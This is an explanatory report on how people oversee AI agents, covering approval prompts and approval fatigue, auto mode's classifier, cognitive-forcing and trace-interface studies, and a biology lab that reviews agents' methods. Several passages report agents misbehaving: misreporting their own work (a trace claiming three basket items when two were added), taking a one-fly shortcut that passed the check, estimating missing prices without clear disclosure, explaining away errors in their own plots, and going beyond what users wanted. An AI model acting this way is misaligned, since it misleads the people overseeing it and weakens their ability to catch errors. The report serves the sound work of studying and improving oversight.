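The two can be reconciled, because even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and interrupting an agent does not require watching it closely. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A developer can notice that an agent is taking too long without reading anything it has written, as some of the interviewees did. In another 5%, the user had changed the requirements partway through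 the task, which is a small-scale form of drift.

The increase with experience may also partly reflect which users stay. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

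Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (individual actions an agent takes through its tools) made by agents that customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. This share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These are upper estimates of the involvement visible in the records, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none. But customers' staff may have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic could not see it. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

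These figures don't measure how carefully users paid attention. A log can record that a person clicked "approve" after ten seconds, but not whether they spent that time reading the command or answering a message. If a turn passes without an interruption, the user may have watched it and seen nothing wrong, or may have been away from the screen. The logs also don't list the errors that users missed, so Anthropic cannot calculate what share of all errors users caught.

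### How an approval prompt works

An approval prompt is one of the few points where a log shows a person making a definite decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the default at the time, which let Claude Code read files and search text freely but required it to ask before running a command or modifying a file.

An incident from the company's internal log shows what such a prompt asks of a person. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and they may exist on the user's own computer or on a server that colleagues share. With manual approval, the request would go like this:

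1. The agent lists the branches on the server and picks out those whose names match a pattern.
2. It writes a command to delete them.
3. Claude Code pauses before running the command and shows it to the user.
4. The user accepts it, refuses it, or accepts it and chooses not to be asked about such commands again.
5. If the user accepts, the command runs and the branches are gone.

The pause comes at the right moment, since the deletion may be hard to undo. But the user cannot tell from the command whether a colleague still needs one of the branches, or whether the agent has misunderstood a request meant to cover only the user's own computer. To find out, the user has to go back through the list and perhaps ask someone, while the rest of the work waits.

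Most permission prompts concern harmless actions, so a user who accepts without checking is nearly always right and finishes sooner. Each time this happens, checking seems a little less worthwhile. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

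### What a 97% approval rate can and cannot show

In the same article, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. The company suggests that many users approve them by reflex.

The approval rate alone does not show whether a developer refuses the right actions. In a hypothetical example, two developers each receive 1,000 prompts, 30 of them for actions they should refuse. One reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30, while the other refuses 30 at random and catches about one of the bad actions on average. Both have an approval rate of 97%, so someone has to know which actions were bad to tell the two developers apart.

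Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they exercise judgement when they have something substantial to judge. This is not evidence that they neglect the prompts, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one if they prefer another approach.

A controlled test provides better evidence for the company's suspicion. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

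The testers worked in an environment made for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The decline over a session may also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous command. But the testers caught so few dangerous commands overall that real developers could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

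Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the test, because it used the results to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each risky action and blocks those it considers dangerous. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands in the test. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. It had missed 17% of the 52 real cases in the earlier account in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded in the same account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

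### Asking people to think before they approve

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent wears down the attention and skill that the job depends on. To make people better at approving, they say, designers should build in moments that require thought. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Passi also worked on the interview study and on *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the agreement between the three works is not independent confirmation.

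Two proposals would add a step before a person clicks "approve". In one, people record their own view or decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. In the other, when the stakes are high, they answer a question such as what assumption the approval rests on.

In the branch example, the developer would write down which branches should be deleted before seeing the agent's command. If the command covered more than the list, the difference would be obvious. Alternatively, the developer might see the command first and have to write down the assumption behind approving it, which is that nobody else is using these branches. Writing that down might lead them to check. The written answers would also help anyone who later had to find out why the branches were deleted.

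People can type "looks fine" as automatically as they click a button, so these questions would have to be rare. Mitchell and colleagues therefore combine them with ways to reduce the number of prompts, such as letting the agent act freely within set limits and grouping related changes into a single review. They also consider the objection that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that search engine users only have to judge results, while people supervising an agent have to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

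#### The evidence from cognitive forcing

Much of the support for recording a view first comes from research on cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The rest of the time, it suggested replacing a different one.

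Some participants had no advice. Others immediately saw the advice with an explanation and, in some cases, the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining designs used cognitive forcing in one of three ways. Participants had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Each person worked through two blocks of questions, with a different design in each. A block usually had 12 scored questions and three wrong suggestions.

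| Average result | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the rate at which people found the right ingredient despite bad advice, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer recording a view first over a simple delay.

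Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference, so if it helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt a little when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the advice was sound, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this gap, and it could be due to chance, but it would be expected if forcing also produced some false corrections. A team would still want forcing if following bad advice did much more harm than rejecting good advice.

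On average, users rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their ratings of trust, preference and difficulty did not differ significantly from those for immediate advice. The larger problem is that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses a design by asking users which they prefer may therefore pick the one that protects them least.

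Forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait got the whole replacement right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For people low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been due to chance. Both groups did get better at finding the right ingredient.

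Participants did not have to write down a reason in any of the designs, so the experiment supports that part of the proposal only by analogy. They spent about 15 minutes on a task where a quarter of the advice was wrong, whereas a developer may see dozens of harmless prompts before a dangerous one. Forming an independent view of each command would use up much of the time the agent saves. Recording a view first makes more sense for plans, which come up less often and which users already reject fairly readily.

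Anthropic's test could be adapted to test more directly whether writing a reason before approving a command helps people catch dangerous ones. Researchers could require half of the testers to write a reason before approving certain commands, swap in a dangerous command at a random point, and compare how often each group refused it. They would also need to count the harmless commands each group refused and run the sessions well past 50 prompts, where the testers' attention seemed weakest.

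## A clearer record of what a computer-use agent did

Cognitive forcing is meant to change how people review an agent's work, but designers can also change the record itself. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the trace of a computer-use agent and tested whether people then found the agent's errors more often and more quickly.

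A computer-use agent operates software much as a person does, by opening web pages, clicking buttons and filling in forms. It may also run code and edit files. The agent in these studies was Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft. Its ordinary trace lists the steps of the plan, describes each action and the reason for it, and summarizes each group of actions. The trace also shows a series of browser screenshots beside the text, and it ends with the final answer and a short account of how the agent reached it.

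A reviewer can find a lot in such a trace, but has to know where to look. The evidence of an error may be in one screenshot among dozens, or on a page the agent never opened, while the surrounding text reads as if the work had gone well.

### The 90-message log

The 90-message log that Passi and Singh cite comes from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), by Epperson, Fourney and colleagues. They chose the question about presidents' birthplaces, whose correct answer is Braintree and Honolulu, because the Magentic-One agents consistently got it wrong. A user reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read the log's 7,230 words, and would still have to recognise the mistake.

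Epperson and colleagues gave this log and a second one, of 71 messages, to six people with backgrounds in computer science. The participants knew the right answer and the agents' wrong one, and had 15 minutes per log to explain what had happened. For one of the two logs, they had a tool that could rewind the agents to an earlier message, change it and run them again. With the tool, they read for about ten minutes on average before trying an edit. Most preferred having the tool, but they described the errors equally well without it.

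Eight other people then received a list of the errors the first group had found, and had half an hour to steer the agents to the right answer on one question. Two succeeded, so knowing what had gone wrong was not enough for most of them to correct the errors.

An error may also have no single location, so two reviewers who blame different steps may both be right. According to *DoVer* (2026), a paper on automatic debugging, several changes can each repair the same failed run.

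### What people missed in the ordinary trace

For their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited 12 employees of a large technology firm who knew about agents but had never used Magentic-UI. Each participant ran three tasks at once, to imitate how people do other work while a slow agent runs. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again.

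Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium passes in 10 of 12. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

The aquarium task failed in a less visible way. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct total. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

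Participants noticed some of the problems they let pass. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Several changed their goal after seeing a partial result, for example by adding dishes once they had seen the menu. An interface can show whether the agent met the original request, but it cannot by itself show that the user now wants something else.

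### Three ways to summarise a trace

In the second study, 12 employees (eight of them from the first) reviewed tasks that the agent had already finished and decided whether each answer was correct. They could also reply that they had too little information to tell. The full trace was always available, but the researchers added a summary in one of three designs:

- Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
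- Citation gave a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- Specification had a checklist of requirements that a correct answer must meet, and a list of the assumptions the agent had made.

The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand. This method, called a Wizard-of-Oz study, lets a team test a design before building the software for it.

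| Design | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Specification looks best, but each design was tested on a different set of three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so Specification's questions may have been easier to judge. It was also the slowest design. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation, so they may have caught some of the errors through this extra reading.

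When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows the sensible steps of searching, opening a page and reading a price, but not that the agent read the wrong price. Yet participants also felt lost when a summary separated the findings from the order in which the agent worked, as Specification did.

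Participants praised the list of assumptions, and one liked Specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find. On average, they preferred Specification most overall and the ordinary trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which would best help them check an answer, the ordinary trace came first because of its detail.

### Showing what a person can act on

Passi and Singh prefer a few telling cues to a full log, and call this "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency". *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, recommends that interfaces make explicit how the agent's behaviour relates to the user's request, which is compatible with this approach.

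An invented example shows the difference. A manager asks an agent for the cheapest room in Leeds for a 20-person training day on 14 May, from nine to five, with step-free access. The ordinary trace, much shortened, looks like this:

1. Plan: find rooms for 20 people, compare prices, check access, report the cheapest.
2. Searched the web for training rooms in Leeds.
3. Opened a booking site (screenshot 1).
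4. Set the date to 14 May and the capacity to 20 (screenshot 2).
5. Sorted 31 results by price (screenshot 3).
6. Opened the cheapest result, the Canal Room, at £160 (screenshot 4).
7. Scrolled to the list of facilities and found a lift (screenshot 5).
8. Summary: the Canal Room is available and meets all the requirements.
9. Final answer: the Canal Room, £160.

Every step is sensible, but £160 pays for only four hours. The small print is visible in screenshot 4, but the text doesn't mention it. A full day in the Canal Room costs £290, and another room on the site costs £210.

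Here is the same run in an actionable form:

| Requirement or assumption | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free on 14 May | Met | Booking calendar |
| Seats 20 people | Met | Room page, under "capacity" |
| Price covers nine to five | Contradicted | Room page: £160 for up to four hours |
| Step-free access | Unknown | Room page lists a lift but gives no details of the entrance |
| Assumption: one booking site is enough | – | The agent opened no others |

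The manager can now see two problems and what to do about each. She can send the agent back for full-day prices and call the venue about its entrance. She can also decide whether one booking site is enough, which the ordinary trace did not show as a choice.

However, someone or something has to fill in the status column. If the statuses come from the agent's own summary, in which it claims that the room meets all the requirements, the price will get a green tick. Unless the manager opened the evidence for the price, she would then be worse off than with the long trace, where she might at least have studied screenshot 4.

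### What the final interface changed

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built their final interface around the requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Icons beside each item linked to the passage or screenshot that supported it, with the relevant part highlighted. The full trace stayed on the screen, along with links to the original websites.

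Another 12 employees tested the new interface. Each reviewed four answers with it and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and which questions appeared with each interface. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They judged whether each answer was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts below follow from the published percentages and averages.

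| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
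| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

#### Time

Participants who caught an error did so about 41 seconds (15%) sooner with the new interface. Across all answers, participants were only 12 seconds faster. Both differences could be due to chance, since each 95% confidence interval ranges from a large time saving to some extra time.

*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a bigger gain from a different interface. Its eight participants answered a question about a trace in 90 seconds on average, compared with 145 seconds using an existing dashboard. But they were looking up what the agent had done, so the faster times don't show that they would be better at noticing its mistakes. For example, someone could quickly find the price an agent used without realising it was wrong.

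#### Accuracy

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. Even this small rise is misleading as a measure of oversight, because participants caught the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as with the ordinary trace. The rise came from two more correct judgements out of 48, both on right answers that participants no longer rejected.

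The comparison may understate what the interface could do. Participants had a browser, and many carried out the task themselves, which would narrow any gap between the two displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. A study in which people check as lightly as they do at work might find a larger difference, in either direction.

#### Confidence

With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one. The new interface raised average confidence in accepted wrong answers from between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident to almost "quite" confident, slightly above confidence in accepted right answers. A team that relies on reviewers' doubts to decide which cases need a second review would lose a useful signal.

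This rise is the only one of the study's nine effects whose confidence interval excludes zero, and it barely does (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations). It comes from comparing two sets of 11 answers, and some people must have given more than one answer. One borderline result among nine is weak evidence, and a larger study might not replicate it.

One plausible cause is how the annotations were written. The researchers again wrote them by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick if the trace recorded it as met, even when it wasn't. The researchers suspect that a row of ticks made participants more confident. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

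An automatic version could use a separate AI system to check each requirement against the screenshots instead of the agent's account. This might remove some false ticks, but the system would also make mistakes, and this study cannot show how people would respond to them.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

The ticks and highlights are a form of explanation, and people have long hoped, with good reason, that explanations would make AI advice safer. Someone who receives only a recommendation must either trust it or redo the work. If the system also shows reasons for the recommendation, the person can test them and may be able to reject bad advice without redoing the work.

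Early experiments seemed to support this. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) discusses one in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained its predictions, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In the other recent studies the paper compared, people also improved with explanations but still did worse than the AI by itself. Explanations that merely persuaded people to agree with the AI more often could have produced that pattern.

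Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the recommendation, and for logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

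On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%. Explanations produced no significant improvement on any of the three tasks.

That average concealed two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer generally made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. If *p* is the share of questions the AI gets right, then

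*change in overall accuracy = p × gain when the AI is right − (1 − p) × loss when it is wrong*

When *p* is 84%, a gain of one percentage point on right advice cancels a loss of more than five points on wrong advice, and the loss it can cancel grows as the AI becomes more accurate. A team that tracks only overall accuracy would see no change, even though its reviewers had become worse at catching errors.

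The book reviews were an exception. There, explaining the recommended answer improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided, and that seeing them taught people to rely on the AI less. After every question, participants learned whether they were right, which reviewers at work rarely do.

The researchers also tried giving an argument for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have become more suspicious without knowing the right answer. As with the trace designs, the help people preferred did not reliably make them more accurate. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw explanations of this kind written by a person found the AI's help useful, compared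 with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

More recent work on language models suggests the same. Explanations did not help the programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, and the final trace study fits this pattern. But Helena Vasconcelos and others argue in a 2023 paper that explanations can reduce overreliance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite this paper and connect it with the effort of checking. If a system communicates in a cumbersome way, people check less, or spend longer checking than the task would have taken them.

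These findings suggest that an explanation helps people reject wrong advice when they can check it against something other than the system's own output, when checking takes less effort than redoing the work, and when they know enough to recognise a failed check. The false green ticks don't meet the first condition. A persuasive argument for a wrong logic answer doesn't meet the third, because someone who cannot solve the question is unlikely to see the flaw. In the training-room example, a link to the small print would meet all three. No single experiment here varied all three conditions, so this is an inference from studies with different tasks and people.

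Timing may also matter. Several participants in the final trace study wanted to change the agent's requirements and assumptions and have it act on the changes, but the trace was available only after the run. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues) reports that people can effectively supervise a plan by inspecting and refining its intermediate reasoning, although whether this is worthwhile depends on the effort, control and risk involved. If the manager had seen before the run that the agent planned to compare listed prices without checking the hours, she could have corrected the plan in one sentence.

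## A biology laboratory that checks how an agent reached its answer

Reviewers in the trace studies had to decide whether an agent's answer was right. Scientists also need to know how the agent reached it, because other researchers will rely on the method as well as the result. Passi and Singh followed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test whether agents can do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept.

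The tasks include running an analysis, calculating a summary statistic, drawing a plot and documenting the steps. The team gives the same task to several agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and repeats it with different versions and instructions. The researchers set the conditions in advance, let the agent run without continuous monitoring, and then examine its output, trace and logs.

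Reviewing results after the agent has finished suits this work, because a wrong result does no harm until somebody relies on it. This kind of review may also become more common. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva predicts that scientists will start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight, though the company would benefit if that happened.

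Passi and Singh quote meetings held at one unnamed laboratory between October and December 2025. They describe a few cases closely enough to show how an error can escape notice, but they do not report how often agents took shortcuts, how many errors the team missed or how long the reviews took. In *AI in Science*, Singh calls his research on scientists' use of AI "more descriptive than evaluative".

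### One fly in place of the group

In one task, the agent had to measure how fruit flies responded to a small LED light. The flies had been filmed while the light went on and off, and tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average each of the two measures across the flies.

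The agent produced a tidy file with figures inside the margin of error that the test allowed, and the team at first believed the agent had succeeded. When they reviewed the procedure, they found that it had used one fly, which had an especially large amount of labelled data, to represent all the others. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

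The same shortcut can pass on one data set and fail on another. These speeds are invented, in millimetres per second, and the tolerance is 0.5:

| | Set A: light off | Set A: light on | Set A: change | Set B: light off | Set B: light on | Set B: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly 1 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Fly 2 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Fly 3 | 12 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Fly 4 | 11 | 17 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
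| Correct group average | 10.25 | 16.25 | 6 | 10 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Shortcut, using fly 1 only | 10 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Error of the shortcut | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

On set A, all three of the shortcut's figures pass. On set B, the shortcut gives the right speed with the light off but greatly exaggerates the effect of the light, which hardly changed the speed of three of the four flies.

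The shortcut is misleading even on set A, where the real changes range from 4 to 8. If the agent copies fly 1 four times, every change is 6, and anyone who used those figures to judge how consistently flies respond would be far too certain. A list of each fly's figures would reveal the copying, because four real flies would almost never have identical speeds.

A reviewer can also catch this shortcut without reading the trace, by testing the agent's code on more data. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues did this routinely in a separate study of agents analysing fly behaviour, *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026). For tasks based on video, they typically gave the agent 3 videos and then ran its code on all 44. To pass outright, the code had to meet the standard on at least 95% of them. A shortcut with an independent 90% chance of coming within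 tolerance on each video would have only about a one-in-six chance of passing.

A reviewer who has only one data set can change it slightly and run the agent again. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* proposes such tests to find out whether an agent's conclusion reflects a stable pattern or noise. If a reviewer removed fly 1 from set A, at least one figure would be out of tolerance, whichever remaining fly the agent chose to represent the group.

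#### Does the method matter if the answer is right?

Passi and Singh think it matters how an agent reached its answer. They define a method as an agreed way of doing a task that lets other people trust, reproduce or contest the result. An agent may reach a useful answer through improvised steps that nobody has agreed to and that the final figure does not show.

Horstmann and colleagues argue that for routine stages of an analysis, scientists care whether the software is correct and robust, not how it works inside. They advise testers to accept any solution that meets the definition of the task.

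The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An agent that averaged the flies in an unusual order would get the same answer on every data set, so neither side would have a reason to object. Using only one fly changes what is being measured, and the method will eventually fail on new data. But testing on many data sets still requires a meaningful score. Data & Society's *Simulated Flies* (2026) describes models that predict a fly's next movement. A model can get "99 percent of the signal right" by predicting that each frame will repeat the last one, which teaches a biologist nothing about flies, however many videos the researchers test it on.

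### Checking leg movements on a graph

In another task, the agent has to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance, when the leg is on the ground, or swing, when it is in the air. Tracking software records the position of each leg tip in every frame. The agent converts these positions to speeds, smooths out the jitter, and applies a rule to choose the label. It also needs a second file that records when the fly was walking, because the labels are misleading when a fly is grooming or standing still.

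Ryo showed Passi and Singh a few graphs that he uses as a quick check. The first plots the positions of the left and right front leg tips over two seconds. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something went wrong before the labelling began.

Another graph shows the smoothed speed of a leg tip, with a dotted line at 20. "Below 20, it's on the ground. Above 20, it's moving," Ryo explained. This threshold is easy to check because he can see on the graph where the speed crosses it. He did not consider it the only valid rule, since a trained classifier could also take account of posture and neighbouring frames. Shading marks the periods when the fly was walking, and the labels should apply only to those periods.

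#### The one-frame shift

An error in numbering the frames can pass all of these checks. Python counts from zero, while MATLAB, which is common in laboratories, counts from one. Suppose a MATLAB file records that a fly starts walking in frame 100. In Python, that frame is number 99. An agent that looks up number 100 gets the next frame instead, and every later label may be wrong in the same way. The code runs without an error, and the graph looks plausible because a shift of one frame is too small to notice.

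The harm depends on how scientists use the labels. Suppose a leg swings for 5 frames and then stands for 10, over and over. If every label is one frame late, the first frame of each swing and the first frame of each stance are wrong, which is 20% of the swing frames and 10% of the stance frames. Each swing still appears to last 5 frames and each stance 10, so scientists measuring how long the legs stay on the ground would get nearly the right answer, but if they wanted to know what the fly's nerves were doing when a leg lifted, they would look one frame too late.

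| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right leg traces alternate | The agent plotted the wrong body part, or the same leg twice | The agent swapped left and right, or shifted both traces by one frame |
| Smoothed speed against the line at 20 | The signal is still jittery, or the threshold is in a poor place | The speeds belong to another leg, or the labels are one frame late |
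| Labels appear only in the shaded walking periods | The agent labelled grooming or standing still | The shading is itself wrong, or is one frame out |
| A few labels compared with the original video | The labels are one frame late | Faults in parts of the video that nobody compared |

The first three checks follow from Ryo's graphs. The fourth is a simple addition to catch the numbering error. It works best when a leg visibly lifts off, because frames in the middle of a long stance look much alike. A laboratory can also try to prevent the error by steering the agent. Horstmann and colleagues added notes on frame numbering differences to their instructions where the agent needed them.

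Passi and Singh give the graphs as an example of real-time monitoring, because a scientist could look at them before the agent uses the labels. But Ryo had no built-in monitoring system, and nobody measured how many errors he caught by checking the graphs.

The agents that Horstmann and colleagues tested were poor at checking the graphs themselves. When they looked at images of their own work, they more often misread the image, explained away a problem or looked at the wrong thing than found and fixed an error. One submitted a tracking result in which every marker that belonged to a fly was visibly to one side of it. The agents also passed on swing and stance in only 2 of 12 attempts, although most of their programs sensibly accounted for how a fly's legs move relative to its body. These agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer models may read graphs better.

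### When the task or the reference is wrong

A reviewer who compares an agent's work with a reference answer assumes that the reference is right. Passi and Singh mention flawed references only in passing, but Horstmann and colleagues describe several that they found while preparing their tests.

In one task, agents kept failing on the same few experiments, and when the researchers looked closer, they found that the reference answers had flipped coordinates. In another task, the scientists' own code handled some angles incorrectly, and their definitions of certain measurements contained errors that several rounds of peer review had missed. A reviewer who changed the agent's answer to match one of these references would have made a false correction.

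Repeated failure on the same item is a reason to inspect the reference, but it doesn't prove the reference is wrong. Every agent also failed to track the flies' bodies accurately, in that case because the task was too hard for them. A Stanford (2025) article on errors in AI tests warns that a flawed test can promote a weak model and penalise a better one.

The swing and stance test had a subtler weakness. Horstmann and colleagues scored the agents by their agreement with the scientists' program rather than with hand-made labels, so an agent lost marks when it correctly labelled a step that the program had mislabelled. The pass mark allowed some disagreement, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

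#### How much to tell the agent

The main example of steering in the fieldwork is how the team worded the agent's instructions. Team members argued over how much of the scientific method to include. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code for reading the data.

Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. The agent would then appear to reason well when it was only assembling steps that a scientist had chosen. A minimal prompt makes the agent's own assumptions easier to see and is closer to ordinary use, since most scientists will not write out every detail of a method. The team therefore wanted to know whether an agent could succeed with different wordings of a task and succeed repeatedly with the same wording.

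This objection applies to testing, but a scientist who only wants a correct result has no reason to withhold a good method, except the effort of writing it down and the cost of running it. In one small experiment, Ryo found that the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt used more tokens, the units of text that determine the price.

Horstmann and colleagues ran into both problems. Their early instructions for the leg task described the scientists' own threshold method, and agents followed it. When the researchers removed the description, the agents tried a wider range of methods. In a statistical task, the instructions were too vague about what counted as one observation. If ten flies take 100 steps each, for example, an analyst could count ten observations or a thousand, and the larger number can make a weak effect look certain. Agents made different choices,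 some of them defensible, until the researchers specified what to count.

The longest tasks required agents to carry out the whole analysis, from raw video to final statistics, and none of the 12 attempts passed the last stage. Claude Code's average score on these tasks was the same whether it received a short description of the goal or full instructions for every stage.

### Who should answer for the result

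If the one-fly result had reached a published paper, readers would have blamed the scientists who signed it. Passi and Singh want the builders and deployers of agents to share that responsibility. They propose that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They want deployers to secure access to the logs in advance and to treat an unacceptable method as a reportable incident, even when it causes no other harm. They cite Amazon, where executives responded to major shopping outages by requiring more documentation and a second reviewer for high-risk changes.

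Their argument builds on the idea of a moral crumple zone, which Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A moral crumple zone protects the system by leaving the blame with its operator, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver.

Elish illustrates this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe that helped set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects to explanations that ignore the people who shaped what the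 operators could see and do.

There is still good reason to name one person who must answer for each piece of work, because when several people share responsibility, each may assume that another has done the checking. A biologist might check the leg graphs and leave the file formats to a programmer, who assumes that any shift would show up on the graphs. A named person has a reason to ask whether anyone compared the labels with the video. It also helps in an emergency if everyone knows who can stop the agent. Passi and Singh themselves want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, order a new run or contest a result before others rely on it.

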